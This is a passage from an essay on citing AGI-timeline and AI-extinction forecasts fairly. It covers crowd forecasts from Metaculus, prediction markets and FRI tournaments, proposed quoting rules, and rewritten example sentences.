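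To see whether the models had influenced people, Spiro looked at 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. He compared the last crowd forecast before that November with the first one after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved somewhat towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But it had also moved towards the truth, and the models' answers tended to lie in that direction too. After he adjusted for this, each ten-point gap between the models and the crowd was associated with the crowd moving only 0.23 points further towards the models, with an uncertainty range from 0.27 points away from them to 0.73 points towards them.

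The study did not detect an effect, but it was too small to rule one out. If the true influence was as large as the estimate, the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting it, and Spiro calculates that a proper test would need about 500 such questions. The comparison also ended in early 2023, when ChatGPT had been available for only a few months. Metaculus users were unlikely to depend on it anyway, because their crowd was considerably more accurate than any of the three models. People who forecast less often may rely on AI more, but the study did not include them.

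Another part of the study suggests the influence may mostly have gone the other way, from people to models. Before ChatGPT, the human crowd and the models were overconfident on much the same kinds of question. On 16 technology questions, both overestimated the chance of a yes by about 25 percentage points. Spiro thinks the models learned these habits from human writing. The comparison covers only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared in the later questions, possibly by chance. But if Spiro is right, a forecaster who asks a chatbot when AGI will arrive may get back a mixture of already published forecasts, with no sign of where they came from.

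## Rules proposed for quoting crowd forecasts fairly

Published advice on quoting forecasts comes mainly from journalists and traders, who have written about prediction markets since American news organisations began signing deals with Kalshi and Polymarket, and from people on forums who discuss how to report a date for AGI. The journalists mostly had elections and wars in mind, so their rules need some adapting for AI. A few other rules have no published source and are only inferences from cases of selective citation.

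### Wording, link, date, crowd and spread

*Don't just put the chart on the screen* (whirligigbear, 2026) gives the most detailed checklist, written for journalists who cite prediction markets. Whirligigbear recommends that they link to the exact contract, mention unusual terms and past disputes over payment, compare exchanges, and report how much people have traded and how much money is available to trade near the current price. The writer trades on Kalshi and runs a website that may earn fees from it, although the advice mostly makes market prices look less authoritative.

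whirligigbear's example is a *Wall Street Journal* article on possible American airstrikes, which showed Polymarket charts without these amounts. Total trading in the contract on a strike on Colombia was $135,696, less than two ordinary days' trading in the shares of a struggling chocolate retailer. A few thousand dollars could have moved the price for a while.

*Prediction markets for newsrooms*, a page from Orrery, a company that sells market research tools, adds the time of the reading and a warning that a contract may be narrower than the headline. Ånestrand did most of this without a checklist in his survey of AGI questions. He also said his figures were correct at the time of writing and told readers to prefer the live ones.

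Metaculus has no trading, so the nearest equivalent to trading volume is the number of forecasters. Reporting that number is an inferred rule, and it would show when a crowd has only five or 17 people. Quoting the question's wording prevents a speaker from presenting a forecast of weak AGI as one of AGI, and giving the date prevents an old forecast from passing as current. A link lets readers check both, but the page changes, so a link without a date may lead them to a different number.

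A speaker can supply all these details and still mislead. "1,900 forecasters" sounds like a lot of evidence, but their shared errors may make them worth fewer than a dozen independent ones. The number of traders in a market can mislead in a similar way. Vincent's *Prediction Markets, News Reporting and Ethical Stakes* reports a study of 1.72 million trading accounts in which 3 per cent of traders did most to move prices towards the right answer. Trading volume can also be partly fake. whirligigbear cites an estimate that about a quarter of Polymarket's volume is wash trading, in which people trade with themselves to make a market look busy.

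Spread is the hardest of these details to fit into a sentence. In a forum discussion about explaining AGI dates to the public, one user suggested giving the median and both quartiles, as American universities do for the test scores of the students they admit. Another thought three numbers would confuse more than 90 per cent of people. A third proposed saying that leading forecasters cannot rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This wording is easy to say aloud and conveys uncertainty, but listeners can't tell whether "cannot rule out" means 5 per cent or 30.

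The Metaculus product manager who replied to Narayanan and Kapoor would keep the numbers because, she said, people read phrases such as "very unlikely" very differently. She pointed to an exercise in which 23 NATO officers interpreted such phrases. Narayanan and Kapoor think that numbers about AI catastrophe are no better, because policymakers turn them back into vague impressions. They would rather people stated their fears bluntly, without a percentage. The case for numbers seems stronger for dates and test scores, because forecasters will eventually find out whether they were right.

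### What kind of number it is

*What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* points out that a "two-year AGI timeline" could refer to a median, another percentile or a conditional mean, which is the average wait in the cases where AGI does arrive. An ordinary average is undefined if there is any chance that AGI never arrives.

When the team behind the scenario *AI 2027* published a new model in December 2025, several newspapers overstated the change in its forecast by comparing the team's old mode, the single most likely year, with the new model's central estimate. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, lists the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and the *Daily Mirror* among them. The mode can be much earlier than the median when a distribution has a long tail of late dates. In one of Daniel Kokotajlo's distributions the most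 likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance of arrival by then, and his median was 2030.

The newspapers also treated the default forecast on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, although it used his colleague Eli Lifland's assumptions. The team accepts part of the blame, since it had not displayed its old medians or new mode prominently. It has since changed the default to Kokotajlo's assumptions. Its complaint implies that anyone reporting a change should compare the same statistic, from the same person, for the same milestone. Following this rule takes only a few extra words, but it doesn't stop a speaker from choosing a convenient starting date.

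Vincent, who directs journalism and media ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, asks for a similar distinction between polls and markets. A candidate polling at 60 per cent and a contract priced at 60 cents look alike on a television screen, but the poll reports what people say they will do, while the price reflects what bettors believe, weighted by their money. He calls it a category error to treat the two as interchangeable. The label "market-implied probability" would avoid the error, though on a thinly traded contract it might only make an unreliable number sound scientific.

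Quoting the chance of AGI by a fixed year can also help, because a median date can move a long way when beliefs change only a little. This rule is an inference from a forum user's remark that a two-year shift in someone's median may change the probabilities by only a few percentage points. The change was larger on Metaculus's general AI question. If probability rises steadily between the quartiles, the chance of general AI before 2030 was roughly 45 per cent in February 2025, 30 per cent that October and 40 per cent in October 2026. A speaker can still choose the year for which the change looks largest. The chance of AGI before 2030 will also shrink as 2030 approaches without AGI, even if nobody becomes more doubtful about AGI.

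### The process and evidence behind it

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to publish a clear explanation of their process and the evidence they considered. They praise the XPT for this, but think policymakers should ignore surveys that simply collect researchers' answers and report the totals. They don't want a probability to carry authority by itself. Someone quoting a forecast could do the equivalent by briefly stating who answered, how and on what basis.

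An account of the forecasters' reasons would often make the number less persuasive. Narayanan and Kapoor read the XPT participants' reasons and found mostly speculation rather than quantitative models. One idea was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. No speaker could summarise all the reasons, so the rule would still let speakers choose the silliest or the most frightening. Narayanan and Kapoor's own three examples have this weakness, because readers can't tell how typical they are.

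An inferred rule is that the explanation should also cover what the forecasters expected people to do about the danger. A reader commenting under the essay compared AI with an asteroid. If everyone is confident of diverting an asteroid, the chance of extinction is close to zero, but that is no reason to cancel the diversion. People could make the same mistake by citing the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction from AI as a reason not to regulate it, because the estimate was based partly on the assumption that governments would do so.

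### Several crowds on one page

FRI publishes the answers of experts, superforecasters and the public separately. This is FRI's own practice rather than a rule for people who quote it, but it makes it easy to give two crowds' answers to the same question. whirligigbear's advice to compare exchanges has a similar purpose. Quoting two crowds or comparing exchanges would prevent a speaker from presenting one convenient crowd as "the forecasters". The speaker would have to give at least one more number, and a second definition if the crowds answered different questions. A speaker can still choose the second crowd for effect, for example by contrasting experts with a public that has barely thought about the subject, or by adding a group with mostly the same members as the first.

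A dashboard that combines AGI forecasts on one page makes them quicker to compare. Ånestrand's survey worked partly like one, since he tried to collect every prediction market and Metaculus question about AGI dates and included live versions. A speaker who links to such a page lets the audience see what the speaker left out.

A dashboard is a good list of forecasts to choose from if it shows their definitions, but its average is a poor figure to quote. For example, the simple average of Metaculus's September 2027 for weak AGI, its November 2030 for general AI and the LEAP experts' 2050 is about 2036. No crowd gave that date for any of the three events, and the 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Adding more Metaculus questions would make the average earlier but add few new forecasters.

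### Whose opinion it is

People also repeat dates in conversation without saying where they got them. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few people who give a date for AGI have worked it out themselves, and that most views could come from "the same (e.g.) ten people". He suggested that instead of saying "median 2040", people name their source, such as a researcher who seems to have thought most about the question, or admit that they have no independent view.

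One commenter under the post had seen the problem in 2018, when more than a dozen people told him that AI would soon reach a certain level. They said they had heard it from clever people they trusted, some of whom had heard it from others who cited Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but these people may all have been repeating a single forecast.

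Another commenter recommended keeping two estimates, an independent impression based on one's own reasoning and another adjusted for what others think. Publishing the first would help prevent deference cascades. The commenter admitted that the two are hard to keep apart, because a technical argument can serve as an excuse to trust the person who made it. In mid-2024, for example, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2038 to 2035. He later wrote that he had forgotten why, but that it was at least partly because he had spent time around people who expected AGI sooner.

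The AI Futures Project does something similar by publishing its model's results separately from its members' final forecasts. In January 2026, Lifland's forecast for an automated programmer was about a year and a half later than the model's, and his forecast for AGI was about a year and a half earlier. He gave his reasons for both differences. This separation helps readers a lot in a long report. In a speech, two dates from one person would mostly confuse listeners, and a speaker could quote whichever was more useful as "his real view".

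One inferred rule is to count sources with shared members as a single source, because they can repeat the same mistakes. The nearest published basis for this rule is Clarke's suspicion. A speaker could follow it by writing "Metaculus and Samotsvety, whose members overlap" instead of "two independent groups". However, platforms rarely publish who their forecasters are, which makes the rule difficult to apply. Speakers can also apply it selectively. A critic might count every early date as one opinion of "the effective altruists" but count each survey with a late date separately, although the surveys may share respondents too.

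Another inferred rule is that speakers should name in advance the source they will accept. A speaker who promised to report the general AI question every January, whichever way it had moved, could not then switch platforms or choose a flattering starting date. The nearest published proposal is in The Intercept (2026), where a group called MAD asked news outlets to set clear public policies on how they may use prediction markets. The promise should include grounds for changing sources in case the question becomes outdated, as the one based on the Loebner Prize did. It also doesn't prevent a biased first choice, since a risk advocate who commits to the weak AGI question will probably have an early date to quote every year.

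### Disclosing money, or not quoting at all

News organisations that earn money from a prediction market have another reason to cite it. Tofel, who has drafted newsroom ethics codes, argues in *Rules of the Road for Newsrooms Grappling With Prediction Markets* that these organisations should always tell their audience how they benefit, for example from extra betting. The same rule would be reasonable for an AI company that cites a panel on which its employees sit, though this is an inference. Disclosure adds a sentence, but it can appear where few people will see it. CNBC, for example, puts its notice about Kalshi at the end of its prediction-market stories.

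MAD went much further and wanted news organisations to forbid reporters from citing the markets as valid forecasts. *A Bet Is Not a Poll* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) also urges caution, drawing on the election forecaster G. Elliott Morris. Tofel is less strict. He thinks a newsroom would miss something by ignoring markets on elections or consumer confidence, but that crowds have no special insight into questions nobody can yet answer.

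AGI fits that exception fairly well. Vincent adds that markets do badly when one or two people hold the relevant information, and notes that in 2005 traders gave the White House adviser Karl Rove a better-than-even chance of being indicted, which he was not. The Kalshi contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI has the same weakness, because a few executives will decide the outcome. Still, a ban seems excessive. Without market prices, reporters would probably quote a single executive or critic instead, and readers would have even less to compare that person's view with.

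### Three sentences rewritten

A risk advocate who says "Forecasters expect AGI within two years" is using the weak AGI question. A fairer version, based on the readings of 26 October 2026, would be:

> About 1,900 Metaculus users forecast when a system will be able to pass a long Turing test, do well on academic and programming tests and assemble a model car. They give a 25 per cent chance by March 2028 and a 50 per cent chance by November 2030. In spring 2026, FRI's expert panel gave roughly a 40 per cent chance that AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050.

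For speech or social media, this could be shortened to "Metaculus users see about a 30 per cent chance of general AI within two years, but a panel of experts with a harder definition expects it much later." The 30 per cent is an estimate from the quartiles. The short version leaves out the tests and the size of the crowd, but it keeps the advocate's two-year period and replaces the false certainty with a probability that would still justify a good deal of concern.

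The accelerationist's "Superforecasters put extinction below half a per cent" omits the cause, the deadline, the date of the survey and the other crowd. With those restored, it reads:

> In FRI's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 per cent. A quarter of the superforecasters gave at least 1 per cent, and a quarter of the experts gave at least 12 per cent.

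A short, fair citation would be "In 2022, superforecasters put the chance that AI wipes us out by 2100 at about 0.4 per cent, and AI experts put it at 3 per cent." An accelerationist who also predicts AGI by 2030 should instead quote the 1 and 6 per cent from the follow-up survey, which assumed AGI by 2070. Anyone using the figures to argue against regulation should add that some of the low estimates assumed there would be regulation.

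The critic's "The AGI date keeps slipping" names neither a source nor a period. For Metaculus, a fair replacement in October 2026 would be:

> The median date for general AI on Metaculus was April 2030 in February 2025, June 2033 in October 2025, and November 2030 on 26 October 2026.

A fair short summary is "The Metaculus date for general AI slipped by three years in 2025, but most of that has since reversed." The critic who complained in late 2025 could not have known about the reversal. A fair sentence at that time would have reported the three-year delay and added that the date was only about a year and a half later than it had been the previous December.

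Kokotajlo's own forecasts need the same care. His median for AGI was 2027 in January 2025 and December 2030 a year later, a delay of about three and a half years. But it had been 2029 in August 2021, so it moved later by less than two years over more than four years. In 2018 his median was much further away, at around 2070, a figure the AI Futures Project derived from a forecast he made on Metaculus.

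### Whether people follow the rules

Evidence on how newsrooms quote the odds in practice is patchy. According to the Arizona Daily Star's *Kalshi, Polymarket piled on media deals ahead of the midterms* (2026), a CNN spokesperson said that the network has strict guidelines on which markets to use and cites them only alongside other data. By its own account, CNN also planned to keep the odds off the air during election night coverage. Collapse Life's *Journalism is craps* (2026), a hostile and second-hand source, describes an investigation by two news sites which found that CNN and CNBC disclosed their ties to Kalshi infrequently and inconsistently. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, has added a rule to its ethics code about employees betting on news events, but the rule does not cover how reporters quote the odds.

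The coverage of *AI 2027* suggests that caveats in the original source are not enough. *AI 2027* stressed its uncertainty several times, but the *Guardian* and other outlets still implied that 2027 was a confident forecast. This is only one case, and the year in the title probably contributed. Still, it is a reason to put the date and the uncertainty in the sentence that people will repeat, rather than only in a report that few will open.

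It is less clear whether a fairer sentence gives readers more accurate beliefs. Clarke, Tofel, whirligigbear, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite no experiment that compares readers of a bare forecast with readers of a fuller one. Vincent mentions research in which probability forecasts based on election polls lowered turnout by making the result seem too certain. If that finding is right, how people present a forecast can change what their audience does, but the finding doesn't show that adding a date, a spread or a second crowd's forecast would correct the impression.
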